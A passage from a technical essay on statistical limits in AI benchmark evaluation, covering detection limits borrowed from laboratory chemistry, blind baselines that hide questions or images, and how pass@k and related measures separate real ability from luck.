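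The committee describes how reporting "not detected" can cause trouble when two laboratories test for the same banned substance. One laboratory, with good equipment, finds it. The second, with an older instrument and a higher detection limit, tries to confirm the finding and reports "not detected". The authorities then can't act, even though the two measurements may agree.

Benchmarks of different lengths could produce the same confusion. A model that gets 79 of 198 four-option items right scores 39.9%, above both the LoB and the LoD. On a 30-item test, 12 correct answers make 40.0%, which is exactly the LoB, so the tester reports "not detected". The two scores are nearly equal, but a reader who saw only the verdicts would think that the tests conflicted.

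Hiding low numbers has some merit, because a doctor who sees a result of 7 units may treat it as a real change from last month's 5 when both are mostly noise. Pierson-Perry and colleagues therefore advise that results between the LoB and the LoQ can show that a substance is present, but that nobody should base clinical decisions on the measured level. The committee agrees that laboratories should hardly ever give customers negative concentrations. But it wants them to record every result as it occurs and to tell the customer how they edited the report. For data that anyone can use, *Measurement of near zero concentration* (2001) adds that the publisher should say where to find the unedited results. Most benchmark scores are public, so this stricter rule should apply to them.

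### EP17's graded reports

EP17 suggests a compromise for laboratories that want to report as much as possible. The wording depends on where the result falls:

- At or below the LoB, the laboratory reports that it did not detect the substance and that the level is below the LoD.
- Between the LoB and the LoD, it reports that it detected the substance and that the level is below the LoQ.
- From the LoD up to the LoQ, it does the same or gives the number with a warning about its uncertainty.
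- At or above the LoQ, it gives the number.

The table below shows invented scores for one model on tests in five subjects, each with 198 four-option items. The LoB is 30.3% and the LoD is 36.1%. The LoQ depends on the accuracy goal. If the goal is a CV of 20% for the score after correction for guessing, the LoQ is a raw score of about 42.6%. The last column gives an estimate of the true success rate and the range that contains it with 95% probability, assuming all rates were equally plausible beforehand.

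| Correct answers | Score | Report under EP17's rules | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 22.7% | Not detected, below 36.1% | 23% (17% to 29%) |
| 57 | 28.8% | Not detected, below 36.1% | 29% (23% to 35%) |
| 65 | 32.8% | Detected, below 42.6% | 33% (27% to 40%) |
| 77 | 38.9% | Detected, below 42.6%, or 38.9% with a warning | 39% (32% to 46%) |
| 91 | 46.0% | 46.0% | 46% (39% to 53%) |

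The graded report is easy to read and shows whether the model did better than a guesser. But it gives the first two subjects the same verdict, although the second could plausibly be ten points above chance and the first at most four. EP17 also offers a simpler style that gives numbers only at or above the LoQ. A reader who wanted the model's average across the five subjects would then have only one score.

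The committee's later note, *The edge of reason* (2019), objects to using the LoQ in this way. It accepts that the LoQ can help a laboratory choose a method, but says results below it are "not meaningless" and may be useful for averages and trends.

### Averages of edited results

Editing low results does the most damage when someone averages them later. According to the 2001 note, turning negative concentrations into zeros raises the average and reduces the scatter, and both effects can make an absent substance seem present. Hugging Face created the same problem on its leaderboard when it set below-chance scores to zero.

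Replacing or omitting everything below the LoB has larger effects. The following table gives the average corrected score over many runs of the 198-item test, for a random guesser and for a program that knows ten of the answers:

| What happens to low results | Random guesser | Program that knows 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Below-chance scores become 0 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Scores at or below the LoB become 0 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
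| Scores at or below the LoB are left out | 9.1% | 10.0% |

Setting undetected results to zero almost halves the score of the program that does better than guessing. Leaving them out is worse, because only the lucky runs remain and the guesser looks nearly as good as the better program. Only the unedited scores give the right average for both. A benchmark's publisher can still label each result as detected or undetected, as long as the score appears beside the label.

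### Estimates with intervals

Another way to keep the information is to estimate the success rate with an interval and base any verdict on the interval, not on the score alone. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose this for the UK's AI Security Institute. They imagine a safety rule that treats a benchmark score above 25% as a cause for concern. A rule based only on the score has to treat models that score 24.9% and 25.1% differently, though few people would consider the first harmless and the second risky.

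Their Bayesian approach starts with a prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each success rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, k successes in n attempts give an average estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), the formula behind the estimates for the five subjects above. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) offers similar formulas for graders that give partial credit.

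HiBayES goes further by using a hierarchical model. It assumes that an AI model's success rates on related benchmarks come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. This partial pooling moves a low score based on a few items towards the average of the related scores, but hardly changes a score based on thousands of items.

Luettgau and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimates were 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average of all the items would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two subject estimates, with an interval wide enough to cover both.

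The method can also allow for tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, success rates on the agent benchmark GAIA followed this pattern, and a version of the method that let rates vary between tasks fitted the data better. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later found that, of four methods, hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates when data were scarce, but that AI evaluators still rarely used them.

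Partial pooling needs care when scores are near zero. Suppose a model's success rates on related task sets average 40%, with an SD of about 15 points, and it then fails all ten tasks in a new set. A prior that matches the earlier sets gives an estimate of 20% for the new one, with an interval of 6% to 40%. This is sensible if the new tasks need the same skills as the others. If they need a skill that the model lacks, the prior has raised the estimate for an ability that the model never showed. In response to the general complaint that priors are subjective, Luettgau and colleagues point out that a stated prior is at least open to criticism, but readers also need to see the unpooled result.

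The example also shows that an interval can't always replace the LoB. The interval excludes zero even though the model never succeeded, because the prior had ruled out rates very close to zero. To decide whether a low score reflects an ability, a tester still has to compare it with what a blank would get. HiBayES allows for this by checking whether an interval includes the chance level. On the 198-item test, this nearly always gives the same result as the LoB. They differ only at 61 correct answers, which is just above the LoB but has a 95% interval that barely includes 25%, because the interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end.

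One of HiBayES's rules would be risky for low scores. It treats two models as equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's. A model that gets three of ten four-option items right has an interval of about 11% to 61%. A random guesser tested on 10,000 items would have an interval of about 24% to 26%, so the rule would call the two equivalent. But ten items are too few to tell whether the model is better than guessing, and its true success rate could easily be 50%.

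### Limits before the test and intervals after it

Currie, who gave chemistry its three levels, agreed with the critics about reporting. In *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities* (Currie, 1995), he advised chemists to always report the estimate and its uncertainty, and not to report an undetected result as zero or as "less than" the detection limit. He thought this was compatible with having a detection limit, because only the critical level (the LoB) is meant for judging results.

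Currie considered planning the most important use of a detection limit. He illustrated this with an imaginary system that predicts earthquakes from radon gas. Society first decides how much damage it can accept without a warning. That determines the smallest earthquake the system must predict, and therefore how little radon it must be able to detect. Engineers can then reject a detector whose LoD is too high before anyone relies on it.

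An interval can't be used to choose a test's length, because it can't be calculated until someone has run the test. Suppose a safety team wants to be 95% sure of detecting a model that succeeds on 40% of a certain kind of four-option item. A 30-item test has an LoD of 56.6%, so it is too short. It would detect such a model only 42% of the time, and a careful interval wouldn't make up for the missing items. About 110 items would be enough. Calculating the length in advance matters even more for agent benchmarks, where Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

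The LoD is mainly useful before the test is run. Once the results are in, the team should compare the score with the LoB to decide whether the model did better than a blank, and use the interval to judge how much better. If the score is below the LoB, the LoD still helps a reader judge how much that failure means. "Not detected" would be weak evidence against a 40% success rate on the 30-item test, but strong evidence on the 198-item test.

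## Whether a model shown no question is a true blank

A capable model shown items with an essential part missing is a more realistic blank than a random guesser, but it may not be a true blank. A tester can show the model the answer options without the question, pair the options with another item's question, or ask about an image without supplying it. If the resulting score, called the blind score, beats chance, the model is getting some answers from what remains of the items.

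The idea comes from tests of language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In 2018, teams led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak showed that models could exploit clues in the second sentence alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) applied the idea to multiple-choice tests by giving four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a rule that always gives the most common answer.

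Researchers disagree about what such a result means. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) describes an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model shown only the options might choose the can because it is the only drink, which exploits a flaw in the item. Or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling and that the can is the recyclable option, which takes some of the knowledge that the item tests. The blind score would be the floor if all blind success came from flaws, but if some comes from the tested knowledge, the blank contains some of the analyte, like serum that still has hormone in it after stripping.

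### Legal questions screened against one model

A common remedy is to remove the items that a model can answer blind. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this remedy on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published for judicial candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders per item. Ovcharov rejected every item that Haiku got right five or more times, which a random guesser would do 2.7% of the time. Haiku got 1,419 items right in all eight orders, compared with an expected 0.2 items for a random guesser. The screen kept 8,128 items.

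In August 2026, Ovcharov gave other models 400 of the accepted items without the questions. Three of them tried five phrasings of the instructions:

| Instructions | GPT-5.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 34.3% | 25.5% |
| Only "choose one option" | 46.3% | 32.3% | 26.5% |
| Original without the word "legal" | 49.0% | 31.0% | 23.6% |
| In English instead of Ukrainian | 52.1% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
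| Described as a guessing task | 47.9% | 33.0% | 22.0% |
| *With the question, for comparison* | *95.7%* | *73.8%* | *57.8%* |

For 400 four-option items, the limit of blank for random guessing is 114 correct answers, or 28.5%. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it under every phrasing, and Nova Pro never did. The phrasing changed a model's blind score by three to six points, but the gap between GPT-5.6 and Nova Pro was always at least 19 points.

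Screening with Haiku removed the items that Haiku could answer blind, but left many that stronger models could answer blind. On all 8,128 accepted items, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% blind and Haiku scored 20.4%. Haiku scored below chance because the screen had kept the items on which Haiku's preferred option was usually wrong. If a designer screened a benchmark with one model and then used that model's blind score as the floor, the floor would be lower than the score expected from random guessing.

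A preference for certain answer positions doesn't explain the high scores. Ovcharov put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its accuracy with the correct option in a given position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. Nova Pro's added up to 108.5%, which is within the margin of error of 100%. Sonnet's added up to 142.7% and GPT-5.6's to 200.9%.

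Memorization is harder to rule out, because the questions and answers have been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option per item and asked models to supply it. In the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the hidden options almost word for word and GPT-5.4 reproduced 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the items. They were no better at answering those items blind than the others, but the margins of error were wide and the test didn't include GPT-5.6.

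### Why one floor won't fit every model

Each model needs its own blind run. With several do-nothing or format-filling agents, the safest threshold is the highest limit that any of them sets, since any agent can stop without acting. Applying that rule to blind models would put the floor for the 400 items at GPT-5.6's 52.4%, and Gemma 3 12B, which scored 47.2% with the question, would count as having no detectable ability. But Gemma scored 23.0% blind on the accepted items, so it must have used the question. It apparently can't use the clues that GPT-5.6 finds in the options.

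The floor can also rise after a benchmark's release. In November 2026, Ovcharov tested five more models on the accepted items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a blind score of 49.3%. Of the 18 models not used in the screening, four beat chance by a wide margin, after allowing for favoured positions. All four were among the more capable models, so a blind score measured with older models may be too low for newer ones.

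Better item design can avoid the problem. Ovcharov ran the same test on 1,655 items from LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% blind, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% with the questions. LEXam's options refer to statements in the question (for example, "i and iii"), so they mean nothing without it. A model that isn't shown the question is therefore very close to a true blank on such items.

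Rewriting the options is less reliable. When Ovcharov replaced wrong options with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's blind score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. That is so far below chance that the options must still contain information about the answers, since a test-taker could score above chance by avoiding the option that looks best.

### How models answer without the question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined models' reasoning to find out which kind of success is more common. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, they tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without the question, and with and without step-by-step reasoning.

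All the models scored well above chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark without the question, and in 25 with it. Longer reasoning hardly helped.

The team then examined 180 pieces of blind reasoning about ARC items, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model, including both right and wrong answers. One researcher sorted them into strategies, and a second labelled 20 of them independently, with 93% agreement. They found five strategies:

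- recalling facts about an option
- eliminating options that are false
- noticing what some of the options have in common
- inferring the missing question
- using a shallow clue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

Shallow clues were more common in the reasoning behind wrong answers. When a model inferred a question and answered correctly, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. This is good evidence that the blank often contains some of the tested ability. It doesn't show how much, because a model that has seen an item in training could also "infer" its question. The written reasoning also may not reflect how a model chose its answer, though it passed some basic checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90% of the time.

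Other cases were clearly flaws. In one question about what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. This strategy stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

*BenchMarker* applies this distinction by counting an item as having a shortcut only if models answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The 6% figure may be too low, because Balepur and colleagues also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a memorised question would count as a legitimate inference. The AI judge that compared the questions agreed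 with people 82% of the time, so it could also have misclassified some items.

Answer options give a model help that a person asking an open question wouldn't provide, even when the model's inference from them is legitimate. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options and found that reasoning models were especially good at using the options. Removing the options better tests whether a model can find an answer unaided, but makes grading harder.

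### Answer frequencies and swapped questions

Some clues require neither reasoning nor subject knowledge. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) tested a baseline that never reads the question and always picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.1% on 3,842 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, where chance was 25.0%. A random guesser's LoB on that many items is about 26.2%, so its score would count as a detected ability, even though the baseline uses only a tally of past answers.

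Mantha also paired questions with the options of other questions. Over 44 training runs, accuracy on these mismatched items averaged 24.2% and never exceeded 26.7%. The best run scored 56.1% on the intact items, so the model had learned to use the question.

A model given the wrong question may look for an option that fits it, and so ignore clues in the options that it would use if it had no question. Swapping the question is therefore a good test of whether a model uses the question, but it can underestimate how much the options reveal about the answer. Testers who want a floor should also run the options alone.

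### Image questions without the image

The dispute is easier to settle for benchmarks meant to measure vision. A model may know a lot of medicine, but it can't read a scan it isn't given, so it is a true blank for vision even if it isn't one for medical knowledge.

A model can score high without seeing all of a question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described details of images that didn't exist. The team also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions, it beat the leading models and the average radiologist. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

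The 70% to 80% figure needs careful interpretation, because a random guesser would keep 100% of its accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also describe the blind score as larger than the gain from adding images, and treat that gain as the visual part of performance. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, a gain of 28 points. But the images might also have been enough to answer many of the questions the model got right without them. If vision works equally well on the items the model can and can't answer blind, the model would solve (76.0 − 47.9)/(100 − 47.9), or 54%, of the items by vision alone.

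The instructions also affect the floor. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said that the image was missing and told it to guess. Testers should therefore use the same prompt for the blind run as for the real one. *HumanVQA* (2026) used a plain grey image for models that can't run without one.

Other results range from severe leakage to almost none:

- *MMGist* (2026) gave five models only the text of several benchmarks. The blind score was highest on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, at 66.7%.
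- In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), most models fell to about 50% on 300 two-way questions, often by giving the negative answer every time.
- In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a blind model passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts and 63 others once or twice. Its average score was therefore between 4.8% and 8.8%, and most of the passes were luck on two-way questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly blind. When they compared three models, this left only 25% of MMMU-Pro. But three independent random guessers would leave only 42% of a four-option test (0.75³), so luck could explain much of the removal. The method also creates the same bias as Ovcharov's screen. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions of a five-option microscopy benchmark, below the 20% expected from guessing. *DatBench* (2026) handles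 luck better by testing 27 models blind and requiring more of them to succeed before it removes a multiple-choice item.

### One score against three floors

The table shows how much the choice of floor matters. It applies the corrected-score formula to Sonnet 4.6's score of 73.8% on the 400 legal items, using three different floors. The last column does the same for a hypothetical score of 38% by a model with Sonnet's blind score.

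| Floor | Value | Corrected score, from 73.8% | Corrected score, from 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 65% | 17% |
| Nova Pro's blind score | 25.5% | 65% | 17% |
| The model's own blind score | 34.3% | 60% | 6% |

Comparing the model's score with random guessing shows that it did better than luck, but not how. Nova Pro's blind score would reveal any clues obvious enough for a weaker model to use. Here it revealed none, so a tester who ran no further check would wrongly conclude that there were no clues. Only the model's own blind score can show whether the question helped it.

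The choice hardly affects the estimate for the high score, but it changes the estimate for the low score by a factor of three. The right choice depends on whether the nine points between 25.0% and 34.3% come from flaws in the items or from legal knowledge, and they probably come from both. One of Ovcharov's items asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the real wording without seeing the question, and subtracting the blind score would remove credit for that knowledge. But a test-taker who knows no law might also notice that two options are nearly identical and guess that one of them is correct.

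Subtracting blind scores without rescaling is even worse. GPT-5.6 leads Sonnet by 22 points when both are shown the question. Seeing the question adds 43 points to GPT-5.6's blind score and 40 to Sonnet's, so subtraction would shrink the lead to about four points. GPT-5.6 had less room to improve because it already got more than half of the items right without the question.

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, argue for subtraction at the level of single options. Their method measures how much the question raises the log probability a model gives each option, then normalises the result. They found that the options mattered more than the question in about 20% to 60% of the choices made by several older open models. The method is useful for measuring the question's influence, which can differ from what the model knows. If the question raises a correct option from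 60% to 90% and a wrong one from 1% to 5%, the wrong option has the larger rise in log probability before normalisation, even though the model is nearly sure of the right answer.

Comparing the two runs item by item is a better way to test whether the question helped. The imagined score of 38% is 152 correct answers, 15 more than in the blind run. If the question turned 15 wrong answers right and no right answers wrong, it almost certainly helped. If it turned 75 wrong answers right and 60 right answers wrong, a gain that large would happen by chance about 11% of the time. Testers should publish both runs' answers to each item, along with both totals. A claim that a model uses the question or the image should rest on the difference between the runs. For a claim about subject knowledge, a reasonable range lies between the score corrected for random guessing and the score corrected for the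 model's own blind score.

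## Whether repeated attempts find ability or accumulate luck

Most of the limits calculated so far are for one attempt per item. Developers often allow many attempts and report pass@k, the share of items that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Extra attempts can reveal an ability that a single attempt would usually miss, but they also make it more likely that a model solves an item by luck.

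### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make exactly k attempts at each item and count the items with at least one success, but the result is noisy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reduced the noise by making more than k attempts at each item. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, using n = 200 attempts at each problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

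Suppose c of the n attempts at an item succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only failures. The share of choices with at least one success is therefore

pass@k for one item = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

and the benchmark's pass@k is the average over all items. If the model's true success rate on the item is p, any k independent attempts include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average over all the choices has the same expected value, so the estimate is unbiased.

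Suppose one of four attempts succeeds, and let k be 2. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts include the success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate, 1/4, into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives 43.75%, but this method gives results that are too low on average. If the true rate is 25%, the correct value is 43.75%. Over all possible outcomes of four attempts, the estimator averages 43.75%, while the formula with the observed rate averages 39.1%.

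A worse mistake is to put a benchmark's average score into the formula. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the result is generally not pass@k. A model that always solves half the items and never solves the others has a pass@10 of 50%, but the formula would give 99.9%.

The estimator also assumes that the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a study of AI-written code, points out that people break this assumption when they treat test cases run on one program as separate attempts.

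### One curve for luck and rare ability

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ applies whether p comes from ability or from luck:

| Source of success | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four options | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| A real ability that works 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.4% |
| A one-in-a-thousand guess | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 64% |
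| A fixed floor of 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

The second row describes a real HumanEval problem, which asks for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of text. Codex had a 0.5% chance of solving it in a single attempt. A random string of characters would practically never pass the tests, so a success is good evidence that the model can sometimes write such a function. Over all 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

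On a multiple-choice test, luck alone could produce the same rise. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a method for training reasoning models, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason.

The last row is the fixed floor of τ-bench's airline tasks, which more attempts neither raise nor remove. A related problem affects agents on benchmarks that start from the same state every time. A program that stores one successful run and replays it blindly could fail if a button moved, yet *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) shows that its expected score on these benchmarks equals the agent's pass@k.

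### Limits for ten attempts

If a blank's attempts are independent, it solves an item at least once in k attempts with probability

G = 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ

where g is the guessing rate. The LoB of pass@k comes from the same binomial calculation as for single attempts, with G in place of g.

The table applies this to 198 four-option items and compares three ways to score the same ten attempts. It gives the LoD for a model that has the same success rate on every item and for one that always answers some items correctly and guesses on the rest.

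| Measure | LoB | LoD as a success rate on every item | LoD as a number of known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.3% | 36.1% | 27 |
| Average over ten attempts | 26.6% | 28.3% | 9 |
| pass@10 | 97.0% | 35.1% | 151 |
| pass^10 | 0% | 65.7% | 1 |

Pass@10 takes ten times as many attempts as the ordinary score and is hardly better at detecting an evenly spread ability. It is far worse at detecting known answers, because a guesser already solves nearly every item at least once. Averaging the same ten attempts instead lowers the limit of detection for both. Pass^10, the share of items solved on all ten attempts, can detect a single known answer, since a guesser has only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a given item right ten times in a row. But it often misses a model that succeeds 60% of the time on every item.

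On tasks that no blank can pass, pass@k and the average are equally good at detection, because a model that succeeds at least once has solved at least one task. For 100 such tasks, making ten attempts at each instead of one lowers the LoD from about 3% to 0.3%, if the model has the same success rate on every task. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance, g, of succeeding by luck, both measures still have an LoD just under 0.8%. Pass@k works well as a test for ability only while k × g is much less than 1.

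Pass@k has one advantage over the average in that it counts a faulty item only once. Suppose a grader accepts any answer to one of 100 tasks. If a blank attempts each task ten times, it gets ten successes from the faulty task, but its pass@10 rises by only one task.

These limits assume that a guesser guesses independently on each attempt. If a blank instead picks one option per item at random and repeats it, all four measures have the same LoB, 30.3%. The calculated limit for pass@10 would be much too high, and the limits for the average and pass^10 would be too low. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, calculates its confidence intervals over items instead of attempts because repeated attempts at one item are not independent. Running a blank model several times would show how often it repeats its answers.

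The tester should run the blank at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. This is because varied attempts are more likely to include a success, but they are also more likely to include a lucky guess.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

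The main dispute about pass@k is whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds reasoning ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. In RLVR, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This clearly raises the average score.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests covered three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on six benchmarks, and further tests covered programming and questions with images. The trained models led when given few attempts per problem, but the original "base" models usually caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model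 led by about nine points at 128 attempts per problem.

Longer training widened the gap. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems held out from the training set:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pattern was less consistent on MATH500, an easier set. After 150 steps, the trained model still led at k = 256, 97.2% to 96.2%, and fell behind only with more training.

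Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already solve nearly everything the trained model could. They listed the problems each model solved on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23.

These counts are weak evidence by themselves. The team typically made 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem. With that many attempts, a program that guessed evenly among the thousand possible answers would solve about 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its LoB would be 23. Neither model solved more than 23.

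The number of correct answers to each problem is much better evidence. A guesser would average about one correct answer in 1,024 attempts at a problem. The chance that it would get six or more correct answers on at least one of the 30 problems is less than 2%. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts would average ten correct answers, so it almost certainly isn't guessing all answers equally often.

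Real models don't guess evenly, however, and some answers are easier to guess than others. Yue and colleagues therefore made several checks:

- They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25.
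- They asked the base model to answer AIME problems without any reasoning and removed those it occasionally got right. Eighteen problems remained, and the curves looked similar.
- Among the hardest solved problems that remained, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six.
- They tested programming, where lucky success is very unlikely. The base model overtook the trained one there too.

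The AIME check is small, and its result of five out of six is compatible with a true share as low as 36%. The programming results are stronger evidence that luck doesn't explain the whole effect, though weak software tests can let wrong programs pass.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

One reply is that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the pass@k formula, but c counts only the attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

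One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version of it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with or overtook the trained one, as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is especially useful because the contest was held after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much less clear on MATH500 and another contest set, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

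There were too many solutions for people to read, so a small AI model judged the reasoning several times and the team checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. The chance that the judge accepts at least one bad solution grows with k, as does the chance of a lucky answer. If a model reaches a correct answer by bad reasoning 20 times and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad reasoning, it will accept at least one bad solution 64% of the time. This error should help whichever model guesses more. Wen and colleagues think that is the base model, so the error is unlikely to explain the trained model's lead. The judge could account for some of the lead if it wrongly rejected untidy but valid solutions, because base models tend to write less orderly answers.

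The two teams' findings are hard to reconcile fully. Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes, while Wen and colleagues found that bad reasoning often produced them. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-32B and the same trained version of it on AIME 2024. But Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning on few problems, and their AIME check used smaller, 7-billion-parameter models.

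### Counting only repeatable successes

Another reply is to ignore items that a model rarely solves. In a different paper titled *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) proposed Cover@τ, the share of items on which a model's success rate is at least τ. If a model succeeds half the time on every item, its Cover@0.2 is 100% and its Cover@0.8 is 0. If it always solves half the items and never solves the rest, both scores are 50%.

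They also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ at threshold τ. When k is 1, every threshold counts equally. When k is 256, about 92% of the weight is on thresholds below 1%. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures how many items a model solves at least occasionally.

Their main example is a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The base model's pass@k reached 100% after 8,192 attempts, but a program that guessed evenly among the 30 answers would have a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts. On a harder version of the problems, the base model did well at thresholds below about 1%, but its score fell sharply at 2.5%.

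The averages below are over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. GRPO is a common training algorithm, and KL-Cov is a variant intended to keep a model's attempts varied.

| Model | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| Trained with GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Trained with KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

These results show that the trained models solved far more problems reliably. They don't refute the claim that the base model could solve more problems occasionally, because Cover@0.2 counts only problems that a model solves in at least 20% of attempts. A problem solved 0.5% of the time wouldn't count, even if luck couldn't explain the successes.

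The threshold also has to suit the answer format. A guesser is right 25% of the time on four-option items, so with enough attempts it would pass a 20% threshold on nearly every item. With a 50% threshold and ten attempts, it would pass about 8% of items. Lucky passes become rare quickly as the threshold rises. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a guesser with five options gets all ten attempts right on about one in ten million items.

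A threshold slightly above the guessing rate would keep more of the rare abilities, but it needs many attempts per item. For AIME, the six correct answers in 1,024 attempts calculated above correspond to a threshold of about 0.6%.

### Which crossovers are real

Some of the published crossovers may be noise. Pass@k estimates at neighbouring values of k use the same attempts, so a few problems can pull a long stretch of one model's curve below another's. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, counted a crossover as real only if a confidence band for the whole curve showed the trained model ahead at some k and behind at a larger k.

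Yang retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a different set of 1,000 problems. The base model overtook the trained one in all four cases, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only one crossover met the criterion, and none did after correcting for the number of models tested. The others may still be real, because Yang estimated that similar tests would often miss a small real loss.

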